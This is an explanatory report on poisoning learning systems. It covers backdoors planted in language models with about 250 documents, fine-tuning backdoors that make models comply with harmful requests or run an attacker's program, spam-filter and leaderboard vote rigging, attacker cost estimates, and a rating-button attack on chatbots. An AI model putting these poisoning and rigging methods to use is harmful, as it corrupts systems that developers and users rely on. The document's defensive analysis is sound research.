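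The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. If a developer limited each source to 0.01 per cent of 260 billion tokens, a single source could still supply 26 million tokens, about 62 times what the attack used. With ten times as much text, the same limit would allow 260 million tokens, but the attacker would still need only about 420,000 if the pattern continued.

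### Tests of proportion and order

The larger models in this experiment had more clean data, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects might have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the text help separate these effects for the two smaller sizes. Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing model, the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, from its halfway point with a different backdoor, which switches the model's output from English to German. They varied the poisoned proportion of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, whatever the proportion.

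A model learns in batches, making one update from each group of examples, and the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. When every example in a batch was poisoned, the attack took about four batches of 1,024, or some 4,100 examples, to succeed reliably. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the attack. The result was similar whether the poisoning began a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway through or almost at the end, so the clean text the model had already seen gave no protection.

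They found much the same in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on a smaller set of example conversations. Here the backdoor made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the fine-tuning set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When the backdoor was meant to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent whether the set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5 per cent of the smallest set, while 90 are 0.09 per cent of the largest.

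Clean data did help when it came after the poisoned examples. When Llama was trained on all the poisoned examples first, continuing the training on 100,000 clean ones brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, also mattered. On GPT-3.5-turbo, reducing it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The number needed therefore depends on how the developer trains the model, but barely on how much clean data is mixed in.

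### Why clean data doesn't dilute a trigger

A likely explanation is that ordinary web pages hardly ever contain the trigger, so they do almost nothing to contradict the attacker's examples of what should follow it. Similarly, if only the attacker's emails contain a word, other emails give SpamBayes no evidence about that word.

Suppose a spammer can get his own messages marked as good, and puts the invented word "zorvix" in each. SpamBayes adjusts the raw score of words it has rarely seen:

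*f*(*w*) = (*sx* + *N*(*w*)*P*(*w*)) / (*s* + *N*(*w*))

Here *N*(*w*) is the number of training messages that contain the word, *x* is the score of a word the filter hasn't seen before, and *s* controls how slowly the score moves away from *x*. No honest message contains "zorvix", so its raw score is 0, and after *k* hostile messages its adjusted score is *sx*/(*s* + *k*). If *s* is 1 and *x* is 0.5, 20 messages lower the score from 0.5 to 0.024. The formula doesn't include the amount of honest mail, so the result is the same with 10,000 honest messages or 10 million.

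"Budget" is different because honest people use the word. If the provider had ten times as much honest mail in the same proportions, the 101 attack messages would raise the word's score to 0.23 instead of 0.68. An attacker competes only with the honest examples that are relevant to the same question. The number of such examples for "budget" grows with the training set, but there are none for "zorvix", so the attacker's share of the relevant data is 100 per cent from his first message.

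This also explains why 250 documents can be enough to poison a language model even though there are limits on how far an attacker can move an average. Every honest request pulls the centre of Kloft and Laskov's detector back towards its proper place, but almost no honest document corrects a language model's habit of producing gibberish after a trigger that doesn't appear outside the poisoned documents.

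Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, a copy fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German to 72 per cent of test questions that mentioned Michael, and never to questions that didn't mention him. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

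Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, and a simplified version shows how it works. Suppose *N* poisoned examples contain both a task (writing lists) and a trigger (the name), and show some behaviour. Another *M* clean examples contain only the task and don't show the behaviour. The model gives the task a weight *a* and the trigger a weight *b*, and training makes this total as small as possible:

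*N*(1 − *a* − *b*)² + *Ma*² + λ(*a*² + *b*²)

The last term penalises large weights. Without clean data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so their effects can't be separated and each gets a weight of *N*/(2*N* + λ). Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, so as *M* grows, *a* falls towards zero and *b* rises towards *N*/(*N* + λ). With 250 poisoned examples and λ set to 100, the trigger's weight rises from 0.42 towards 0.71.

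If the attacker uses no trigger and wants the behaviour everywhere, the model can fit it only through *a*, which equals *N*/(*N* + *M* + λ). This is close to the attacker's share of the data and falls towards zero as clean examples are added. With a trigger, the limit depends on *N* and λ but not on *M*. The attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, because twenty-five would give a weight of only 0.2 however much clean data there was.

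The clean data has to resemble the poison for this to work well. Clarke and colleagues found that unrelated instructions didn't bring out the backdoor on their own. Adding them weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a different account, based on how strong, or conspicuous, a trigger must be at different poisoned shares. If the share falls to a hundredth of its original value, the trigger must be ten times stronger for a simple linear model, but only about three times stronger for a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do. This helps to explain why tiny shares can be enough, but the share still matters in the formula. Between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models, the poisoned share fell by a factor of 22, so by this formula the largest model should have needed a trigger about twice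 as strong. The experiment used the same trigger throughout, so either the trigger was stronger than the smaller models required or the theory leaves something out.

Damage to a model's general quality does appear to depend on the share of poisoned data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted increasing fractions of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage rose roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction. They also prove that, under smooth, idealised conditions, the damage is generally proportional to the square of the fraction, so cutting the attacker's share to a tenth would cut the damage to about a hundredth. The real models followed a different power. Because these models were all trained on the same amount of text, the number of corrupted tokens rose with the share,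 so the experiment can't show which one matters, and the case for share rests on the theory.

### How much the number varies

Producing gibberish is a harmless behaviour that is easy to teach. According to Anthropic's account of the 250-document study, it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The study also did not show that such a backdoor would survive the safety training developers do before release. When Souly and colleagues imitated that training on their German-switching models, it greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo and nearly removed it from Pythia.

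Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both the harmful behaviour and the safety training. They trained models from scratch and turned them into agents, which can run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program when it encountered a file path containing a particular company's name. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens. After further training on clean data only, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests, compared with 13.1 per cent for the 600-million-parameter agent.

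That is much stronger evidence of danger than gibberish, but it took 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues still saw some success when poison made up 0.0005 per cent of the training text, or 500,000 tokens. They used the same amount of training text for every model, so their results don't show whether the number of poisoned examples this attack needs would stay constant as the clean data grew.

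Another agent backdoor, which makes a model issue hidden calls to outside software, needed more examples than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with the numbers of poisoned and clean examples varied separately. A run counted as a success if the backdoor worked at least 90 per cent of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. These results show that a large share can't make up for too few examples, but they test dilution less well than the Llama and GPT-3.5 experiments because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, rather than a hundredfold.

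An attacker can also choose his examples better. Most experiments pick them at random, but Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) found in *Pick Your Poison* that this can badly underestimate the risk. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, changing only which poisoned examples they used and keeping their number, the clean data, the trigger and the target behaviour fixed. The attack's success rate ranged from 3 to 80 per cent.

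Testing every combination would be impossible, since there are about 10²¹ ways to choose 9 examples from 900. Muhamed and colleagues trained a program on a few hundred trial runs to predict which sets would work, then tested only the most promising. This raised the success rate by an average of 30 percentage points over the best earlier selection methods. An attacker would need to run similar trials, though predictions from small trials carried over to full-scale fine-tuning. An operator therefore can't treat the number at which random examples fail, such as Souly and colleagues' 100 documents, as a safe allowance.

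### Limits on volume and control over admission

A percentage limit is suited to attacks on judgements that many honest examples also influence. It can stop someone from shifting an average or making a common word look like spam, and it should limit general damage to a model's quality. But the operator has to count whatever the model learns from, which means counting the different words in each message as well as the messages for SpamBayes, and tokens as well as documents for a language model, since a document may be as short as a sentence or as long as a book.

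To stop an attacker from planting a trigger, the limit has to be a fixed number of examples, often a very small one. If the mail provider let one person supply 1 per cent of its 10,000 daily reports, he could send 100, five times as many as the spammer needed for "zorvix". A daily limit may not be enough, because old reports can stay in the training set. A spammer restricted to ten a day could then build up 250 in 25 days. The limit would have to cover all of his reports that the model still trains on.

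The provider can enforce such a limit only if it knows which reports come from the same person. Text on the open web may not be tied to an account, and one person can write on many sites, so developers need to control which sources enter the training set. Fine-tuning sets are small enough for this to be practical, and a developer can keep strangers' text out of them until somebody has checked it.

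Anthropic also says the attacker's main difficulty is getting into the training set, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. The 250-document study didn't test a single long page, and poison packed into few batches worked less well, so lengthening one page may be a poor substitute for having many. But limiting only the number of documents wouldn't stop an attacker from trying it.

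Most of what an attacker posts may never reach training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has about a 0.13 per cent chance of entering a training set. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the set has to post on about 190,000 pages. Limiting how much one person can post would then help even against a trigger, which needs only a small number of poisoned documents, because the attacker has to make so many attempts to get them admitted. The paper considers posting on that many pages feasible with automated commenting.

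## What an attack costs by hand and by script

At one comment a minute, a person would need about 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work, to post on 190,000 web pages. A program needs hardly any labour once it is written. The case for a limit relies on this difference in labour.

An attacker pays a fixed cost *F* to prepare, which includes finding out how the system collects data and perhaps writing a program. He then pays a marginal cost *m* for each input he submits. If he submits *N* inputs, the attack costs him

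*F* + *mN*

Suppose a spammer wants to supply 20 per cent of the mail provider's reports for one day. If the provider receives 10,000 honest reports that day, he must send 2,500, bringing the total to 12,500. At one minute per report, sending them by hand takes about 42 hours. A script that takes him 10 hours to write and then runs unattended saves him time on any attack of more than 600 reports.

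The script saves much more if he wants to keep the attack going. The provider trains each night on that day's reports alone, so he has to send another 2,500 every day. That would take a permanent staff of five or six people by hand, but no further labour with a script.

If the provider's staff spent a minute checking each report, the honest reports would take 167 hours a day and the hostile ones another 42. The staff can't skip the honest reports because they don't know in advance which those are. A spammer working by hand would spend as much time as the staff spend checking his reports, while one with a script would spend 10 hours once and take up 42 hours of staff time every day. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same imbalance in computer security generally. Defenders keep paying for monitoring, training and incident response,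 but an attacker can produce another convincing message for almost nothing.

### What a filter adds to the cost

An automatic filter can check reports far more cheaply than staff can, but it misses some. If it stops a fraction *p* of hostile reports, only 1 − *p* of them get through. To have *n* reports accepted, the spammer has to submit *n*/(1 − *p*), and his total cost becomes

*F* + *mn*/(1 − *p*)

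| Hostile reports stopped | Submissions needed for 2,500 accepted | Labour by hand | Labour by script |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 42 hours | 10 hours |
| 50% | 5,000 | 83 hours | 10 hours |
| 90% | 25,000 | 417 hours | 10 hours |
| 99% | 250,000 | 4,167 hours | 10 hours |

A filter that stops 90 per cent of an attacker's data is a strong defence against someone working by hand, because it turns one week's work into ten weeks' work. It barely affects someone using a script, who can send ten times as much data with almost no extra effort.

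In an appendix to *TARE*, a paper on measuring the side effects of backdoor defences, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) argue that filtering only multiplies the number of submissions an attacker needs. They apply this to the attack that needs 250 documents. A filter that removes 90 per cent of hostile documents raises the number the attacker must submit to 2,500, and one that removes 99 per cent raises it to 25,000. They consider neither number a barrier on the web. They would like researchers to report how much a filter adds to the attacker's costs, which none of the defence papers they surveyed did.

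The same arithmetic applies to everything else that keeps hostile data out of training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that 0.13 per cent of planted comments reach a training set, so an attacker needs about 770 comments for each one that gets in. If a developer added an independent filter that stopped 90 per cent of the comments that would otherwise get in, the attacker would need 7,700. To get 250 documents into the training set, the attacker would have to plant 1.9 million comments instead of 190,000.

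### When one pattern exposes the whole batch

Xu and colleagues say their conclusion assumes the filter is approximately independent, meaning that catching one hostile item doesn't make it more likely to catch the next. Scripted reports may violate this assumption. If 25,000 reports praising the same advertisement come from accounts opened in the same hour, a rule that catches one may catch them all.

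Suppose the filter misses one scripted pattern in ten, and treats all reports with the same pattern alike. Each report still has a 10 per cent chance of getting through, but the whole batch now succeeds or fails together. Sending 25,000 reports with one pattern gives the spammer no better chance than sending 2,500. He has to try new patterns, and on average he needs ten to find one that works. If each takes 10 hours to design, the attack takes him 100 hours. The filter still multiplies his work by ten, but that now includes the slow work of designing patterns as well as the quick work of submitting reports.

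The attacker may also lose his accounts. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), which is about evasion rather than poisoning, says a rejected input can harm an attacker more than an accepted one, because it may lead to rate limits, blocking or an investigation by staff. Even attacks designed to be stealthy set off a few hundred alarms, which the paper considers plenty to alert a defender. In the mail example, a filter that stops 90 per cent of 25,000 independent reports flags 22,500 of them. If staff investigated one flagged report in a thousand, they would look at about 22.

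Language models make it easier for attackers to vary the patterns in what they send. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker once had to choose between sending many generic messages and spending a long time on a few tailored ones, but can now tailor messages to many people at very low cost. They add that spelling mistakes and stock greetings are no longer reliable warning signs. Their examples are about deceiving people by email, so they don't show how much more poisoned data would get past a filter.

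Generated texts can still share a pattern that makes them detectable. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 automated accounts on the social network X that used a language model to write posts. Yang and Menczer found the accounts because some had accidentally posted phrases such as "as an AI language model". A more careful operator could have removed those phrases, so this case doesn't show that generated batches are usually detectable.

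Hostile reports share a purpose even when their wording is perfectly varied, but that purpose is hard to detect because honest people also act alike. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) measured this problem in a retrieval system, which looks up stored documents to answer questions. An attacker uploads several documents designed to appear in the results for the same questions, and the operator looks for uploads that appear together. Honest people also upload batches on one topic. At every setting that wrongly flagged up to 10 per cent of honest uploads, the attacker still took an average of 4.5 of the top ten results. The defence removed all the attacker's documents only when it also flagged every honest batch on a single topic. This system doesn't retrain on the uploads, but a mail provider would have the same difficulty telling an attack from a thousand readers who all dislike one newsletter.

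A lack of independence can also help the attacker. A filter that stops 90 per cent of hostile reports overall may stop none of a particular kind. An attacker with a copy of the filter, or a good imitation of it, can test his texts privately and submit only those that pass. He then has to write ten times as many texts, but he doesn't have to submit any more. The factor 1/(1 − *p*) is therefore a useful first estimate, and an operator has to find out which parts of the attacker's work it multiplies.

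### The price of text, accounts and phone numbers

Writing more texts costs very little. Zhang and colleagues give 2026 prices of $2.50 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and $0.75 for a smaller version. These prices are for text the model reads, and text it writes costs more. But 25,000 reports of 200 tokens each total only 5 million tokens. Even at ten times GPT-5.4's reading price, they would cost $125, or half a cent per report.

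A website can try to make each submission require human effort by adding a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Attackers have long paid people to solve them. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama et al., 2010) described services that charged about $1 per thousand. At that price, solving the CAPTCHAs for 25,000 reports would cost $25. Image-recognition programs can now solve some kinds of CAPTCHA, so attackers may not need people at all.

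Accounts cost more because many platforms text a code to a new user's phone before they open an account. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell the use of a number to receive the code, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the study in *Science* that introduced the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), one verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. The Jerusalem Post quotes one of the researchers, Jon Roozenbeek, as calling the costs "absolutely trivial".

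If the mail provider accepts only one report from each account and requires a phone number for each account, the spammer needs 2,500 numbers, or 25,000 if the filter stops 90 per cent of his reports independently.

| Country of the phone number | Average price | 2,500 accounts | 25,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $200 | $2,000 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $250 | $2,500 |
| United States | $0.26 | $650 | $6,500 |
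| Australia | $3.24 | $8,100 | $81,000 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $12,325 | $123,250 |

The limit on reports per account and the filter strengthen each other. The filter forces the spammer to send 22,500 more reports, which would cost him almost nothing if accounts had no limit. If each account can send only one report, the extra reports cost him $5,850 at the American price. If each could send 100, he would need only 250 accounts in total, even with the filter, and they would cost $65.

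An attacker generally needs to pay only the price in the cheapest country, because an account opened with a Russian number can usually act anywhere. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Those rules help a provider only if it requires a local number. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers to others, which makes local numbers more valuable to an attacker. Before national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 15 per cent on WhatsApp and 12 per cent on Telegram, but the researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram.

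These figures understate the cost of a working account. The Cambridge researchers verified American Facebook accounts in 21 per cent of attempts with one large vendor's phone numbers and more than 90 per cent with another's. If an attacker had to pay for failures too, each account verified through the first vendor would cost nearly five times the listed price of a number. The researchers attribute much of the difference to physical SIM cards, which are harder for a platform to distinguish from an ordinary customer's. Attackers also need internet addresses that don't all lead back to one place. Bursztein says rate limits on accounts and addresses have been a major reason that markets selling both have grown.

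Keeping accounts in good standing can cost far more than using them. X's Community Notes asks volunteers to rate fact-checking notes and uses the ratings to decide which notes to show. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) gives a worked example in which manipulating the system costs $30.50, with $30 spent on maintaining accounts and 50 cents on casting votes. The attacker could spread the $30 over several notes by reusing the accounts, but Community Notes can exclude the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, which is likely to include heavily reused accounts.

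Prices for fake engagement show a similar difference. Tech Digest's *Fake social media engagement costs as little as $1.40* (2026) reports prices collected by the security company Surfshark. On TikTok, 1,000 fake views cost $1.40 and 1,000 fake comments cost $140. Surfshark says this is because a view doesn't need a trusted account and still counts after the platform removes the bot, whereas a comment disappears with its account. Surfshark sells security products, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem. But if its explanation is right, an operator can make each contribution more expensive to fake by removing an account's past contributions when it bans the account.

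### Sixty dollars for a web-scale dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues estimated that in 2022, $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of images and captions. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, so each would have cost about 0.15 cents to poison.

The attack was cheap because an attacker could buy expired domains that the datasets still listed. Each purchase would give him control of every image listed under that domain at no extra cost, and he wouldn't need any accounts.

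The $60 estimate depended on which domain names were for sale at the time, so an attack today may cost more or less. Carlini and colleagues recommended that maintainers publish a checksum for each image. A checksum is a short code that changes if the file does, so anyone who downloads the dataset can reject altered images. This also discards images that a website has harmlessly resized.

Later work found that about 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor whatever the size of the training set, so the price per percentage point may matter less to an attacker than the price of getting a few hundred documents in. An attacker could do this by posting comments. If each comment cost as much as a fake YouTube comment, which Surfshark puts at $93 per thousand, posting one on each of 190,000 pages would cost about $18,000. That is probably a high estimate, because posting automatically on sites with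 open comment forms should be much cheaper.

### Rigging the votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then gives each model a rating, chosen so that the ratings predict the votes as well as possible. The predicted probability that model A beats model B is

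1 / (1 + 10^((*r*_B − *r*_A)/400))

where *r*_A and *r*_B are their ratings. The site learns the ratings from data that strangers supply, and a high ranking is good publicity for the company that made the model.

An attacker first has to work out which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that this is easy. Huang and colleagues put the same questions to many models and trained a simple program to recognise each model by its choice of words. With well-chosen questions, it identified most models more than 95 per cent of the time. They then simulated an attacker who votes only when he thinks his chosen model has appeared.

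| Change in rank | Hostile votes | Questions asked | Labour by hand at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 | 300 hours |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | 750 hours |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 3,433 hours |

The labour figures combine the mail example's one minute with the simulated numbers of questions. The attacker has to ask roughly 60 questions for every vote because the site picks models at random from a long list. A script could easily ask that many. Even if the site required a CAPTCHA for each question, solving 45,000 CAPTCHAs would cost about $45 at the 2010 price.

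The model that rose from second to first had about 20,000 honest votes, so the attacker supplied just over 3 per cent of its votes. His share of all the votes on the site was much smaller. As with the word "budget" in the spam filter, he had to outweigh only the honest data on the same question.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can use the other questions too, so that almost every vote can help him. If his chosen model has often beaten model B, a vote for B against some third model raises B's rating. The earlier wins over B then count for more, which raises the chosen model's rating as well. He can also vote against the model ranked directly above his own whenever it appears.

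Min and colleagues tested this on about 1.7 million past votes. In simulations where the attacker knew which models he was looking at, 20,000 new votes raised his model by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 if he voted only when his model appeared. A few hundred votes could be enough to improve a ranking. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes during the attack changed the result by about one place. In several of these tests the model started around 92nd of 129, so the gains don't show how far the same number of votes would move a model near the top.

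Min and colleagues say that a daily limit for each internet address could stop the simpler attack, which may need more than 10,000 questions to gain a single place. An attack that needs only hundreds is much easier to spread over a few addresses, but it takes more preparation because the attacker has to recognise every model instead of one. In a test with 25 models, the researchers collected each model's answers to 4,000 questions and then trained a program for a few hours on two powerful graphics processors.

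Backdoor attackers can also get by with less data if they prepare it better. Muhamed and colleagues used a paid service to fine-tune Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, on 200 clean examples and two poisoned ones. Randomly chosen pairs of poisoned examples made the backdoor work 16 per cent of the time on average. A pair selected through 200 trial runs made it work 72 per cent of the time. Limiting how much data attackers can send may therefore lead them to choose it more carefully.

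Min and colleagues tried three countermeasures in simulation:

- Ignoring a user's next 200 votes after 100 identical choices in a row removed 80 per cent of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever his model was absent. He could avoid this by voting at random instead.
- A statistical test for unusual voters caught one version of the more efficient attack. When the attacker made about 20 per cent of his votes look normal, the test's detection accuracy fell to 20 per cent and he lost less than 15 per cent of his gain.
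- Throwing out surprising results, such as a win for a model with less than a 30 per cent chance, still left him a gain of six or seven places.

The last measure also discards honest votes. If one model should beat another 70 per cent of the time, honest people will prefer the weaker one 30 per cent of the time, and discarding those votes makes the gap between the models look larger than it is.

None of these researchers rigged the live site. When Huang and colleagues published, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. It already used bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and it was adding CAPTCHAs and logins. Huang and colleagues judged that these defences substantially raise the cost of an attack, so their vote counts are for an attacker who has already got past them.

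Honest votes also make an attack harder if there are enough of them. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) predicts that its attacks will work on the site's smaller rankings, such as those for coding and search, which have about 100,000 votes each, but that the main text ranking, with more than 5 million, will require more hostile votes. In either case, an attacker can prepare quickly, since working out which model to nominate, or which language to write in, took less than five minutes on one processor for all 55 models in the study.

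A website can also demand stronger evidence before it announces that one model is better than another. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) analyses a method that deducts a fixed amount from the evidence for each vote that might be forged, and proves how large the deduction has to be. If the deduction is too small by *d*, an attacker is certain to cause a false claim if he adds ln(1/α)/*d* forged wins before any honest votes arrive, where α is the error rate the website has promised. With α at 5 per cent, he needs 30 forged votes if *d* is 0.1 and 300 if it is 0.01. Like an imperfect filter, a deduction that is slightly too small raises the number of votes he needs but doesn't stop him. The deduction must be at least twice as large for an attacker who can change honest votes after seeing them as for one who can only add votes.

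### Paying with computing time

Another way to raise the marginal cost is to require computing time for each message instead of a fee. Dwork and Naor proposed this method, now called proof-of-work, for email in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle that depends on the message, the recipient and the time. Solving it takes a while, but the recipient's computer can check the answer almost instantly. Because each puzzle is different, a spammer can't use one answer for a million messages.

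In a common version, the sender looks for a number that, when combined with the message and put through a hash function, gives a result beginning with 20 binary zeros. The sender can find one only by trial and error, which takes about a million attempts on average, while checking the answer takes one.

Suppose the mail provider requires 10 seconds of computing for each report. An honest user who sends one or two a day would hardly notice. The spammer's 25,000 reports would take about 69 hours of processor time, which he could spread over many machines. At 5 cents an hour for a rented processor, this would add about $3.50 to his costs. For a report to cost as much as an American phone verification, the computation would have to take more than five hours, and honest users would stop sending reports.

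In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make email spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to restrain spammers who use hijacked computers. The two answers were similar. But records from a large internet provider showed that puzzles this hard would stop many legitimate senders from sending as much mail as they already did.

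Their objection is weaker for a report button, since honest people send far fewer reports than emails. But hijacked computers remain a problem, because a spammer who uses them doesn't pay for the computing time. Liu and Camp, in *Proof of Work Can Work* (2006), suggested giving easier puzzles to senders with a good reputation. That would spare most honest people, but it would also give spammers a reason to buy or build up reputable accounts. The cost of an attack would then depend again on the price of an account.

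## User feedback as training data

An attacker who has bought accounts can use them to press feedback buttons. Button presses suit poisoning better than messages or web pages do, because the attacker chooses the label directly and doesn't have to disguise text or hope that honest readers will misjudge it. They are also harder for staff to inspect, since staff can read a suspicious document, but a vote for "good" looks the same whoever casts it.

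Honest users supply little feedback to outweigh the attacker's. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average user of the video platform Kuaishou marks about one in 50,000 videos as "Not interested". *The War Against Spam* (Taylor and Fingal, 2007), an account of Google's mail filtering, reports that users rarely felt the need to check their spam folders for good mail. Taylor and Fingal took this as a sign that the filter was accurate, but it also means that few honest users press "not spam".

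When honest reports of one kind are scarce, an attacker can supply a large share of that kind. Suppose a mail provider receives 10,000 honest reports, made up of 9,500 presses of "spam" and 500 of "good". A spammer who sends 500 "good" reports supplies less than 5 per cent of all the reports, but half of the "good" ones. A limit on his share would therefore have to apply to each button separately.

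The provider can increase the spammer's influence by giving corrections extra weight, which it may want to do because they show where the filter went wrong. If it counts every "good" report ten times, the spammer's 500 reports rise from under 5 per cent of the total weight to about 26 per cent.

### Four campaigns against Gmail

Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to skew Gmail's spam filter. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. His advice included limiting how many examples each user can contribute and not giving too much weight to users' reports of the filter's mistakes.

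He didn't publish the number of reports or accounts involved, or any measure of whether more spam got through. The campaigns therefore confirm that people with a motive to mislead a filter send it false labels in bulk, but not that the labels changed how the filter classified mail. Spammers may have repeated the attempts because the method worked, or only because it was easy to keep trying. The count also includes only the attempts that Google noticed.

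### Feedback against innocent people

Attackers also use feedback to get innocent people punished. In Bursztein's main example, from 2017, a group of users on the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. He also shows a black market post discussing how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. Other attackers want revenge or to hide what they have done.

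Attacking one app or one sender may take far fewer false labels than skewing a whole filter, because there is less honest feedback to outweigh. If the system automatically punishes people once complaints reach a set number, an attacker can get someone punished without changing a model. Bursztein therefore recommends checking whether feedback is authentic and combining it with other evidence before penalising anyone.

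Attackers can also do harm with positive feedback. Bursztein's team saw many cases in which attackers gave fake likes to legitimate content, either to hide which content they were promoting or to get its owner penalised for buying likes. So when an account exceeds a limit, the operator should discard the extra feedback without punishing whoever seems to benefit from it. Otherwise an attacker could get a rival banned by sending too many votes in the rival's favour.

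### What Tay learned

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the best-known case of users corrupting a learning system, but the public evidence that it learned its offensive remarks is weak. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to imitate the casual speech of young Americans. The BBC's *Tay* described it as quickly becoming a "holocaust-denying racist" and reported that Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours. By then it had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

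Microsoft advertised Tay as a system that learned from its users. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the project's website: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". In his apology, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay" and that Microsoft had prepared for many other kinds of abuse. He didn't say that users had retrained Tay. A spokesperson had earlier blamed users who abused Tay's "commenting skills", as quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

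Microsoft did not disclose the vulnerability. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016), people reportedly produced some of the tweets by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, while other replies were Tay's own. Repeating a sentence on request is not learning, because it can leave the chatbot unchanged. Tay may have learned the other remarks from its attackers, from its original training data, or from earlier messages in the same conversation, and Microsoft's statement doesn't establish which.

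Tay shows that attackers can arrive soon after a system opens to the public, so its operator can't count on collecting honest data in the first week. A limit on training data would not, however, have stopped Tay's repeated tweets.

### Changing a language model with its rating buttons

Many chatbots have buttons for rating an answer up or down, and some companies use the ratings in later training. Users can rate only what the model writes and can't insert their own text, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around that restriction. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true answer on heads and a false one on tails, then rates the false answer up and the true answer down. In one example, the false answer is that a "wag" is an African jungle animal that likes apples, and the true one is that no such species is known.

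The coin matters because ratings have most effect when the model is undecided. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability *p*, and a single adjustable number determines *p*. The attacker can reward the false answer only when it appears, which happens a fraction *p* of the time. Each reward then moves the number in proportion to 1 − *p*, because a model that nearly always gives an answer has little room to give it more often. The expected effect of one attempt is therefore proportional to

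*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 0.25 when *p* is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when *p* is 1 per cent, so the coin makes each attempt about 25 times as effective. Rating the true answer down has the same expected effect. Hillel and colleagues checked that models would follow the instruction, and GPT-5 gave the false answer 43 per cent of the time and the smaller Qwen 2.5-7B about 47 per cent.

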